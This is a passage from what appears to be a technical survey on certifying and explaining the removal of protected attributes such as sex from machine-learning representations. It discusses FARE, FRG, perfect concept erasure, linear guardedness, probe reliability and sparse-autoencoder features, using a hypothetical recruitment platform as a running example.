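FARE removes the obstacle by limiting the encoder to k different output lists. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into k cells using questions about their features, and everyone in a cell receives the same list. Training favors questions that separate the task labels while leaving the protected groups mixed.

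Here is an invented example with three cells:

| Cell | Share of women | Share of men | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | Woman |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | Either |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | Man |

If the probe guesses "woman" in cell 2, it is right for 80% of women and 30% of men, a balanced accuracy of 0.55. No probe can do better, even with unlimited computing power. People in the same cell have identical lists, so a probe can't tell them apart. There are only eight yes-or-no rules for three cells, and none has a gap above 0.10.

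The platform still has to estimate these shares from samples. Jovanović and colleagues add three allowances for sampling error, each computed on a separate part of the data: one for the overall share of women, one for the share of women in each cell and one for the sizes of the cells. The error probabilities of the three allowances add up to 5%. If each part contained 1,000 women and 1,000 men in exactly the proportions above, the certified cap would be about 0.28, nearly three times the true value. With 100,000 women and 100,000 men in each part, it would be about 0.12.

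The method worked as intended on health-insurance records, where the task was to predict an index of patients' other illnesses and Z was whether the patient was over 60. A neural network trained on the treated lists had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 0.262, below the certified cap of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same lists, half of them to predict the age group, and all had gaps below the cap. Some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, so a platform that had tested only one type of classifier would have underestimated how large the gap could be.

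More cells preserve more information but leave fewer people in each cell, which widens the allowances. In one series of tests, the researchers varied the maximum number of cells:

| Maximum cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 80.3% | 0.045 | 0.144 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |

The restriction is a significant drawback for a platform with many customers. The researchers' decision trees had at most 200 cells, and at that limit a million applicants would share at most 200 different lists, so no employer could rank two applicants in the same cell. On tasks the encoder was trained for, the best accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of that on untreated data. The loss was often larger on five other medical tasks. On one of them, with the gap limited to 0.20, FARE's accuracy was 74.4%, compared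 with 78.3% for a method without a certificate.

The transfer tests also show that one can infer little about the cap from a single customer's gap. For one task, the researchers chose lists on which a classifier's gap was at most 0.05, but the certified cap for those lists was 0.57.

The counting procedure works for any encoder with a fixed, finite set of outputs, not just a decision tree. Jovanović and colleagues also applied it to ordinary clustering, but the caps were much worse because clustering ignores Z. It can also certify equalized odds if the platform counts separately within each task label and divides the permitted error between the labels. An auditor who has the cells and everyone's Z can repeat the count in seconds.

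### A confidence test built around an adversary

FRG, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2025, keeps ordinary lists of 50 or 100 numbers. The user chooses a threshold for the gap, ε, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Reserve part of the training data, 10% in the experiments.
2. On the rest, train an encoder that preserves as much information as possible while keeping an estimate of the largest gap below ε.
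3. On the same people, train an adversary to predict Z from the encoder's lists.
4. Apply the adversary to the reserved people, pair members of the two groups, and compute a confidence interval for the difference in how often it answers "woman" for women and for men.
5. Release the encoder if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found".

FRG tests only one encoder on a given set of reserved people, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck. The test needs a fairly large reserve. With 1,000 pairs and an adversary that answers "woman" about half the time, the 90% confidence interval extends almost 0.04 to each side of the measured difference, so an encoder could pass a threshold of 0.04 only if that difference was close to zero.

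Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets and allowed a 10% probability of failure:

| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | Thresholds tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census, 1994) | 41,000 | Gender | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Health | 55,000 | Gender | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Income (California, 2018) | 195,000 | Marital status, five groups | 0.16 to 0.48 |

Every method was trained 20 times on different random samples. FRG met the threshold in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Five of the six comparison methods exceeded the threshold more often on at least some datasets, especially when the downstream model was trained to predict Z. The sixth, FARE, stayed within it, but its certified caps were often several times the threshold the user wanted. FRG tended to give more accurate predictions than FARE, particularly at small thresholds.

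Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%. Even if none of the 20 had failed, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The encoder that FRG returns may also be useless for prediction. On Adult, with a threshold of 0.035 and a permitted failure rate of 1%, FRG found no solution under its least cautious settings. Under its most cautious settings it always returned an encoder, but the AUROC on the prediction task was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

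The main weakness is that the proof assumes an optimal adversary, which Luo and colleagues approximate with a separately trained model. An optimal adversary would make the interval a bound on every employer's gap. The confidence test accounts for chance in the choice of reserved people, but not for the possibility that the trained model is weaker than the optimal adversary.

The earlier example, in which group A has the values ±1 and group B has ±3, shows how serious this can be. A logistic regression trained as the adversary gives everyone the same answer, so the measured difference is zero and the encoder passes at any threshold and with any number of reserved people. Yet an employer who invited everyone with an absolute value of 1 would invite all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 1. The adversaries in the experiments were neural networks, which can learn absolute values. But the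 downstream models that checked for violations were also neural networks, so the experiments could not show whether a different kind of probe would have found more.

FRG also requires more from the platform than the methods in earlier sections. Its encoder can take each person's Z as an input, and it draws each list at random. The test covers customers who receive one draw per person, not those who can request several draws for the same person and average them.

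Luo and colleagues tried a version without an adversary. It uses mutual information, which measures everything a list reveals about Z to any predictor, and a formula that converts it into a cap on the gap. The resulting cap is very loose. In one example from earlier work, lists with a mutual information of about 0.035 had a gap of about 0.15, but the formula certifies a gap of 0.15 only when the mutual information is below about 0.0025. On Adult, this version kept gaps near zero when the user had allowed 0.20, and it predicted so poorly that the researchers call it impractical.

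### Perfect erasure and the need to know the distribution

FARE and FRG both allow some leakage. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, study what it takes to have none, so that the treated list is fully independent of Z, and how much other information can survive. Their theory has these conditions:

- The removal step receives only the list, not Z.
- The numbers of possible lists, before and after treatment, and of groups are finite.
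- No list occurs in more than one group, so the original list identifies the group with certainty.
- There are more possible lists than groups.

Under these conditions, the treated list can retain at most H(list | Z) bits of information about the original. H(list | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about a person's list once we know the person's group.

Suppose the pool is half women and half men. Suppose also that 70% of the women have list w₁ and 30% have w₂, while 70% of the men have m₁ and 30% have m₂. The platform releases code P for w₁ and m₁, and code Q for w₂ and m₂. The code is independent of sex because 70% of each sex has code P. It retains 0.88 of the original 1.88 bits, the most that a code independent of sex can retain, and loses only the one bit that identified sex.

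This works because the two groups have the same frequencies attached to different lists. Chowdhury and colleagues call this condition equality up to permutation and conjecture that reaching the maximum requires it. If the men are instead split evenly between m₁ and m₂, the platform can still achieve independence by adding randomness. It gives code P to everyone with m₁ and to a random five sevenths of those with w₁, and code Q to everyone else. Half of each sex then has code P, but the code retains only 0.70 bits, against an upper limit of 0.94.

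To choose the fraction five sevenths, the platform has to know that exactly 70% of women have w₁. If the true share is 60%, then 43% of women and 50% of men receive code P, and an employer who invites everyone with that code has a gap of 0.07. The proof of perfect erasure is still correct, but only for a population in which 70% of women have w₁.

With real data, the platform has to estimate the distribution, so the perfect guarantee no longer applies. Chowdhury and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which spreads each observed point over its neighborhood, on word embeddings and on lists of 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI text model. They report much less leakage than with five existing methods, but note that the distribution may be hard to estimate when data are scarce.

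Retained bits may also be of little use to an employer. The method pairs women's and men's lists by how common they are, not by what they mean, so code P could combine the women with the strongest records and the men with the weakest. An employer who saw code P without knowing the applicant's sex could not tell whether the applicant's record was among the strongest or the weakest.

### Four job families and a linear guarantee

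Ravfogel and colleagues examined whether protection against linear probes is enough for a platform's customers who use only linear models. A version of this is true for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the pool is half women and half men, and no weighted sum with a cut-off can guess sex with an accuracy more than ε above 50%. Then no employer who decides by a weighted sum with a cut-off can have a gap above 2ε. This is the identity from the start of this section, restricted to linear rules.

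LEACE does not guarantee that condition, because equal group means don't limit how accurately a probe can predict the attribute using a cut-off. In the first section's toy platform, one cut-off rule guessed sex correctly for 75% of applicants, so ε is 0.25 and the bound allows the gap of 0.5 that the rule produced.

With more than two possible decisions, even a linear classifier can reveal everything. Take the same toy platform, where each applicant's list consists of two numbers, x and y. An employer sorts applicants into four job families by computing four weighted sums and choosing the largest, as a standard multiclass classifier does:

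| Applicant | Sales (x + y) | Finance (−x + y) | Design (−x − y) | Support (x − y) | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (+1, +1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Sales |
| Woman (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Design |
| Man (+1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Support |
| Man (−1, +1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Finance |

Each sum averages 0 among women and 0 among men, so the sums satisfy linear guardedness. But everyone assigned to sales or design is a woman, and everyone assigned to support or finance is a man. Choosing the largest sum is a nonlinear operation, and it removes the protection, so a second linear model can recover each applicant's sex from the assignments.

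Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if straight boundaries can divide the lists into regions that each contain only one group, some multiclass linear classifier recovers Z almost completely, although no single linear probe can. They tested this on the online biographies after applying the linear method RLACE. They trained classifiers with four to eight labels to reveal gender, and these recovered it perfectly.

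These labels did not correspond to real professions. The theorem and the experiment show what a customer could do, not what a typical profession classifier does by accident. The predictions of ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed much less about gender than those of classifiers trained to expose it. To rely on linear protection, a platform would have to control how many categories its customers use and what they do with the results.

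### A different population

Every bound so far applies to the population the data came from. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity in all populations for the decision rules built on it, unless those rules give everyone the same decision.

Any rule that accepts some applicants and rejects others has a gap of 1 on some population. If an accepted applicant and a rejected one belong to different groups, a population of people like these two has a gap of 1. If both are women, any man gets the opposite decision from one of them, and a population of people like him and that woman has a gap of 1.

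Real shifts are less extreme, and the three-cell example can illustrate one. The platform certified a cap when women were divided 50%, 30% and 20% among the cells and men 40%, 30% and 30%. It then expanded to a region where women were divided 60%, 30% and 10% and men 30%, 30% and 40%. The encoder and the employers' rules stayed the same, but the largest possible gap rose from 0.10 to 0.30.

The largest gap can grow by at most the statistical distance the women's lists have moved plus the distance the men's lists have moved, here 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. But measuring these distances requires lists and Z from the new region, and with those the platform could compute a new certificate.

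Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank whose training data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local branch has 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second. This example is weaker than their theorem, because changing the groups' sizes alone does not affect a gap between rates that are each calculated within one group. The certificate fails only if the branch's applicants differ from the people in the training data within the same group, which is likely.

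There is little evidence on how quickly certificates become outdated. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015, evaluated it on data from 2016, and reported some loss of performance. We can infer little from one year in one state about a platform that enters a new country. Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee still holds if the task labels change, because demographic parity does not depend on them, but they leave changes in the applicants' features or in Z to future work.

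Certificates for equalized odds depend on the task labels. Lechner and colleagues prove that if two tasks have different correct answers, no representation can both allow accurate predictions and guarantee equalized odds for the two tasks, unless the groups have equal success rates. A platform could certify equalized odds for one employer's definition of suitability, but the certificate would not carry over to an employer with a different definition.

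### Other labels and other groups

A certificate bounds the gap between the groups as the platform recorded them. Suppose the platform inferred sex from first names and was wrong, at random, for 10% of women and 10% of men in a balanced pool. Each recorded group then includes some members of the other, which shrinks every gap to 80% of its true size. A certified cap of 0.10 therefore allows a true gap of up to 0.125. This correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the lists. If the platform mislabels mostly women with unusual careers, the true gap could be larger, and the recorded labels alone are not enough to calculate how much larger.

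Changing the definition of a group has a similar effect. Jovanović and colleagues divided the patients in the health records at age 60, but another data user might divide them at 50. For example, a rule might give a positive decision to 60% of people under 50, 20% of those between 50 and 60, and 40% of those over 60. If the three age bands are the same size, dividing at 60 gives both groups a rate of 40%, so the gap is zero. Dividing at 50 gives rates of 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

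Certificates for single attributes can miss an even larger gap between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of female and male applicants, and half of each sex are migrants. The employer invites only the migrant women and the non-migrant men, which is half of each sex, half of the migrants and half of the non-migrants. A certificate for sex and another for migration status could both correctly cap the gap at zero, even though the employer rejects every migrant man and every non-migrant woman.

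If the platform has recorded both attributes, it can certify all four combinations. FARE handles more than two groups by comparing every pair and dividing the permitted error among the comparisons, and FRG has a similar extension. Small groups then limit how strict a guarantee can be. In the Income dataset, two of the five marital-status groups each make up about 2% of the people, so the reserved data contains roughly 230 members of each. After FRG's correction for multiple comparisons, a rate near one half in such a group is known only to about ±0.09, so thresholds as low as those for Adult would be very hard to meet.

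An auditor cannot count the members of a group that nobody recorded, or train an adversary to predict who belongs to it. The theorem on least-privilege learning in the previous section implies that a useful list will usually make some other attribute easier to guess, but it does not identify which one. A platform that has certified its lists for sex therefore has no bound for disability or religion until it collects those labels for at least a sample of applicants.

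## Explaining what a removal step took out

Leakage tests and certificates cover the information that remains after a removal step, not what the step deleted. If no probe can predict sex from the recruitment platform's treated lists, the platform may have removed little besides sex, or it may also have removed experience in nursing or engineering, which correlates with sex among its applicants. The leakage test would give equally good results in both cases, but in the second, employers would lose information they need.

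### A probe that uses the wrong features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that removal steps guided by a probe are prone to this mistake even in conditions that favor the probe. They assume that some numbers in the list depend only on the protected attribute and the others only on the task, and that the attribute's numbers alone separate the groups perfectly. The task numbers then can't make the probe more accurate, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe will still use them if they separate the groups among the people closest to the boundary.

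The proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest person. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on groups it can separate perfectly. A task number can widen the margin even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

In the following invented example, each list has one number that depends on sex and one that depends on skill, and the four combinations of sex and skill are equally common among applicants.

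| Applicant | Original list (sex, skill) | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled woman | (+1, +1) | (0, 0) | (−1, +1) |
| Unskilled woman | (+3, −1) | (+2, −2) | (+1, −1) |
| Skilled man | (−3, +1) | (−2, +2) | (−1, +1) |
| Unskilled man | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (+1, −1) |

A probe that uses only the sex number has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally has a margin of 1.41, the widest possible, so training converges on this probe, and INLP deletes the direction it uses. Skilled women and unskilled men now have identical lists, so nobody can tell which of them are skilled. The sign of the first number still reveals the sex of the other half of the applicants.

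The treated lists are also less fair. Before the removal step, an employer who ranked applicants by the second number would give skilled women and skilled men the same score. After it, every woman scores 1 lower and every man 1 higher. A second round of INLP would delete the one remaining direction and give everyone (0, 0).

To test this on real data, Kumar and colleagues trained what they call a clean classifier, using only examples that shared the same value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help it predict the task label. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its representations. A correct removal step should have left its accuracy almost unchanged. On two sets of tweets, where the attributes were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the attribute and the task label were correlated.

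A common rule for INLP is to stop as soon as task accuracy drops, but this can leave a classifier more reliant on the attribute than it was before removal. This happened in a test on synthetic sentences, where the task was to detect number words, the attribute was sentence length, and the two labels agreed in 80% of examples. At the stopping point, changing only the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

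Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar et al. prove that an encoder that keeps the attribute can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that removes it, while giving the task classifier a wider margin. Training may then select the encoder that keeps the attribute, and auditors cannot detect this from the adversary's accuracy. On both sets of tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the attribute.

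They measured this reliance with a spuriousness score, which uses only people who break the usual association between the attribute and the task:

spuriousness = | 1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier) |

Suppose most skilled applicants are men. If the tested classifier is right for 60% of skilled women and unskilled men, and a clean classifier is right for 80% of them, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

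The experiments cover only INLP and adversarial training, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that other probe-based methods fail in similar ways. LEACE does not train a probe, and in the example above it removes sex completely and keeps skill. It can still remove a lot of useful information if the developer gives it the wrong target. *UNMASK* (2026) describes eight features that looked like shortcuts in a film-review classifier, but a causal test showed that the classifier did not depend on any of them. Applying LEACE to them anyway gave an accuracy of 72.2%, compared with 92.1% for ordinary training, because it also erased much of the sentiment information. This was a single training run, but it shows why an audit should check the target as well as the method.

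### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure each kind of failure separately. Completeness is how fully a step removes its target property, and selectivity is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. They train a validation probe for each property on unmodified representations, then compare the probes' predictions before and after the step using total variation distance (TV). For a yes-or-no property, TV is the absolute difference between the two predicted probabilities of "yes".

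completeness = 1 − TV(prediction after, uniform guess) × k / (k − 1)

selectivity = 1 − TV(prediction after, prediction before) / m

Here k is the number of values the target can take, and m is the largest distance possible from the earlier prediction, so both measures run from 0 to 1. Canby and colleagues average each one over the test data and call their harmonic mean reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

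Suppose that after removal a probe gives an applicant a 55% chance of being a woman. This is 0.05 away from 50%, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 0.9. Another probe's estimate of the chance that the same applicant has a technical degree falls from 90% before removal to 45% afterwards. This is a change of 0.45 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.5. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.64. It is lower than the ordinary average of 0.70 because the harmonic mean penalizes a method that does well on only one measure. A step that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1, but its reliability is close to 0 if the gender probe was confident to begin with.

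Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model must choose between "lock" and "locks". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other property was whether the nearest noun ("keys") is. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

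| Method | What it does to the target | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches it to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Switches it | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Switches it | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

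AlterRep, the best method in this table, doesn't work for hiding an attribute. It uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each list to the other side of each classifier's boundary. If the platform did this to every applicant's list, a new probe could learn the reversed pattern and recover everyone's sex.

INLP and RLACE may also look worse than they are. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so lists from which a method has deleted number are unlike anything the validation probes were trained on. Canby et al. suggest that this explains the low completeness. An auditor should therefore add newly trained probes, as in a leakage test. The old probes show whether an employer's existing model would still work on the treated lists, and the new ones show whether the information is still there. In *MANCE*, Avitan (2026) tries to avoid unnatural lists by confining each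 change to the region that ordinary lists occupy, and reports less damage to other information for a given level of leakage.

In May 2026, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues applied the same measures to two other language models in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. Their own method, HDMI, shifts the list until the model gives a higher probability to, say, "are" than to "is", without using a probe to choose the changes. On the same collection of Wikipedia sentences, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 with Llama-3-8B and 0.89 with the much smaller Pythia-70M. AlterRep scored 0.77 and 0.49. AlterRep's completeness was at least 0.95 on both models, but its selectivity fell from 0.65 on Llama to 0.32 on Pythia. A method's score on one model is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. All the methods in this comparison switch a grammatical property, so the results provide little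 evidence about deleting sex or race.

Selectivity covers only the properties that somebody chose to measure, and the BERT study measured just one. A perfect score can also be the wrong goal, because removing sex has to remove some information about any skill that correlates with it. Removal need not damage unrelated information. In the simulation by Simai and colleagues, the two quantities that did not depend on the attribute remained almost perfectly recoverable. The platform could separate necessary from avoidable losses by testing how well a skill can be predicted among women and among men separately. If the predictions get much worse within each sex after removal, the removal step has deleted more than the difference between the sexes.

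### What deleting gender directions changes

These scores measure how much a removal step changed, but not what it changed. The simplest explanations describe the change geometrically. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, studied the gender directions in three sets of word embeddings. They examined the principal component of the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", as well as the weaker directions that follow it. The first direction explained about 48% of the variation, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%.

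Direct bias, the average size of gender-neutral words' components along a gender direction, fell to almost zero in all three sets after one of these directions was deleted. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of words by how much more similar each is to male words than to female words. Its score fell more slowly as more directions were deleted, and sometimes rose again. Meanwhile, the words moved further from their original positions and lost more of their original nearest neighbors.

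Two of these curves had to look much as they do. Deleting the main gender direction removes components along it by definition, and deleting a further direction at right angles to the others can never bring a word closer to its original position. The WEAT scores and the lost neighbors are better evidence because the arithmetic does not determine them. They support the conclusion that one direction holds the most visible part of gender but not the associations between words. Comparing these results with the effect of deleting random directions, as Belrose and colleagues did for LEACE, would show how much of the loss of neighbors is specific to gender.

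### Pictures of what an adversary hid

Wang and colleagues made removal visible by letting an adversary act on photographs. They trained one network to produce a mask that obscures part of each photograph. A second network tried to guess the person's gender from the masked photograph, and a third tried to recognize the objects or the activity in it. The mask network minimized

β × (difference from the original photograph) + (task loss) − λ × (gender loss)

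In the resulting pictures, the mask sometimes hides the whole person and sometimes only the face or clothing. Objects the model has to recognize, such as a frisbee or a bench, usually stay visible. Anyone can understand these pictures without knowing what a representation is.

The researchers tested the masks by model leakage, an attacker's accuracy in guessing gender from the recognition model's outputs.

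| Treatment | COCO | imSitu |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Black out detected faces | 69.5% | 75.7% |
| Adversary acts on the photograph | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| Adversary acts on a late layer of the model | 64.9% | 62.7% |

The pictures come from the third row. The adversary in the fourth row removed much more, but no pictures show what it removed. Pictures could also easily mislead a viewer. In the second row, hiding faces made almost no difference to the attacker, even though a photograph with a hidden face looks anonymous. Training a new gender probe on the masked photographs would test the pictures more directly.

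### Saliency maps before and after

A saliency map colors each pixel by how much it contributed to a model's prediction. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues compared these maps before and after debiasing in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps* (2025). Their model detected smiles in CelebA photographs, and the protected attribute was wearing a necktie, which correlates with being male. They strengthened the association between neckties and smiles in the training data and drew a rectangle around the place where a necktie usually appears.

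They then calculated the share of a map's total relevance inside the rectangle, the average drop in relevance there after debiasing, and the share of pixels whose relevance dropped. They used a statistical test to check whether the drop was larger than chance would explain.

The original model's maps highlighted the necktie area. Adjusting the decision threshold improved fairness without changing the maps, because it doesn't affect the model's internal calculations. Methods that act on a necktie direction inside the network moved the relevance towards the face. One of them removed almost all relevance from the necktie area, but the model's accuracy fell. Adversarial fine-tuning also reduced the relevance there. Sztukiewicz et al. repeated the analysis with a second way of computing the maps and with hats instead of neckties, and reached the same conclusions.

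This is reasonable evidence about what the smile classifier used, but weak evidence that the attribute was removed. The maps explain one prediction, and a representation can contain an attribute that doesn't affect that prediction. Relevance can also be negative, as it was for smiling people with neckties. If the measures keep these signs, a shift from weak positive to strong negative relevance counts as an improvement, even though the model now depends more on the necktie. Unlike a necktie, which has a fixed place in a portrait, age or ethnicity may affect every part of the image.

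### Features with names

Sparse autoencoders promise an explanation in words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a list as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time:

list = constant + (active features × their directions) + error

A language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), in Anthropic's procedure a model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the description is scored by how well the predictions match the actual activity. Developers can switch a feature off by setting its activity to zero. An auditor sees a list of descriptions and the effect of switching off the features they describe.

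Shan and Mueller (December 2025) used this method in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* to test whether developers can remove bias from a language model without removing its ability to recognize demographic groups. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of names and professions and asked it to assign a race, gender or level of education to each. They measured bias as the divergence of its answers for professions from an even split for race and gender, and from official US statistics for education. They chose 100 features in each layer either by attribution, which picks features that affect the model's answer, or by correlation, which picks features that are active when a particular group is present.

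Switching off attribution features for race reduced bias by 34.2% and lowered the accuracy of recognizing race from names by 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%. For education, the same approach increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to output "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Switching off correlation features instead reduced education bias by about 31%. But switching off only the features picked by both selection methods could increase racial bias by more than 95%.

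The most influential features responded to formal language, technical terms and academic style, not to words about race or gender. Shan and Mueller conclude that the model uses such language as a stand-in for competence and associates it with particular groups. They switched off a hundred features per layer at once, so their experiment supports the claim that these features matter together but does not confirm the description of any single one. Varying the formality of a text while keeping everything else the same would test their interpretation directly. As they intended, the model could still recognize race and gender after they switched the features off, so the experiment is evidence for a decision claim and not for removal.

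In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) propose Select-and-Project, which uses features to find a direction and then deletes that direction from the original list. They applied it to CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. From 16,384 features, they selected the 16 whose activity differed most between photographs of men and women. They then used logistic regression to give each selected feature a weight, and took the weighted sum of the features' input directions as the gender direction.

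The table shows results on CelebA. Gender imbalance compares the gender mix of the top 500 search results with that of the whole collection, and lower is better. The last column is the AUROC for recognizing hair color in the group with the lowest score.

| Treatment | Gender imbalance | Hair color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Switch off features chosen by a linear probe | 0.260 | 0.521 |
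| Switch off the features that differ most | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Delete those features' directions without weighting | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Bărbălau and colleagues attribute the losses in the middle rows to features that represent "human and male" or "human and female" rather than simply "male". In their account, switching these features off also deletes hair and other human traits. Subtracting one kind from the other cancels what they share. The hair-color results fit this account but do not prove it. The paper's claim of a 3.2-fold improvement compares Select-and-Project with the second row. Switching off the better-chosen features in the third row left less imbalance, but with a large loss in hair color. Like INLP and LEACE, Select-and-Project does not protect against nonlinear probes.

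### Can an auditor trust the names?

One objection is that a dictionary of features is incomplete. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent. A concept may be split among several features. Absorption may also occur, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that activate another feature instead (*DECODE*, 2026). For example, a feature for "woman" might not activate on "waitress" because a more specific feature does. Information about sex can also be in the error term, which the feature descriptions do not cover.

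Switching features off also has side effects. In Shan and Mueller's experiment, racial bias fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports the same kind of problem with larger components of a model, where switching one off reduced gender bias but slightly increased age bias in pictures of guards.

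Feature descriptions can mislead. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied public feature descriptions to hospital notes. A feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements. Another, labeled as references to African American people, also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. An auditor who read only the label would have thought that switching off this second feature removed only information about race, when it also removed part of the patient's history.

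An accurate description may not identify a feature, because it can fit many other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) makes this point and notes earlier work in which random baselines matched trained autoencoders on interpretability scores.

One argument for these features is that they reveal things other explanations miss. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the race feature, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in a small model and 80 in a larger one, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race. In a simple task, switching the feature off reduced the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. The benefit was smaller and less reliable in realistic clinical tasks.

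Some of the faults also have remedies. Ahsan and Wallace rewrote the descriptions using hospital notes, and the new ones fitted better. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error term when editing a feature, so that the measured effect comes only from the edit:

new list = old list + (change in feature activity × feature directions)

This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also leaves any trace of sex in the error term untouched. The survey also describes an edit that worked through a route the model did not normally use. Changing a feature and seeing the expected result therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on that feature before. These features are useful for identifying what a removal step may have affected, but an auditor should treat each feature's name as a hypothesis.

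### What an adequate explanation would contain

An adequate explanation of the platform's removal step would begin with the target and the evidence that it is the right one. It would then describe the difference between each applicant's original and treated list, and state how much of that difference it accounts for:

share explained = 1 − |change − explained part|² / |change|²

If the squared size of the change is 10 and the described features leave 4 unexplained, the explanation covers 60% of the change. The platform should report the other 40% as unexplained. Computing the features separately for the original and the treated list would be better than decomposing the difference directly, because sparse autoencoders learn from ordinary lists. Bărbălau and colleagues cite research in which these autoencoders misrepresented other kinds of vectors.

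The explanation should also list what else the step removed. The platform can train new probes before and after removal for each skill or type of experience that employers care about, and report the results separately for women and men. The list should include the properties most strongly associated with sex, because removal is most likely to damage them. Running the step on a clean classifier would show whether it damages a model that never used sex.

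Each verbal description of what the step removed should be tested on new cases, including some chosen to prove it wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label that rests only on selected examples as weak evidence, and one that separates a feature from similar features as much stronger. If the platform says that the step removed signs of having attended a women's college, the lists of Wellesley graduates should change more than those of graduates from similar mixed colleges. The platform should also run its explanation procedure on a step that deletes random directions. If the resulting descriptions look just as convincing, the descriptions of the real step are not evidence of what it removed.

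Finally, the platform can restore only the described part to the treated lists and train a new probe on the result. Suppose earlier probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85 from the original lists and 0.55 from the treated ones. If the new probe scores 0.80, the description captures most of what revealed sex. If it scores only 0.58, the removal step took out something else that revealed sex, which the platform has yet to identify.

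## Whether removal changes the system's decisions

Lowering leakage with a removal step doesn't necessarily make decisions more equal, and developers can make them more equal without lowering it. Leakage only limits how unequal decisions can become, and within that limit a particular employer's model may use all of the remaining information about sex or none of it. To find out what removal did to decisions, an auditor has to measure the lists and the decisions on the same system.

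### Extractable gender and biased predictions

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, studied gender debiasing in models that predict professions from online biographies. They trained the language model RoBERTa on the original biographies and on three altered sets. They made the first by scrubbing, which deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". They made the second by subsampling, which discards biographies until each profession has as many women as men, and the third by oversampling, which repeats biographies to reach the same balance.

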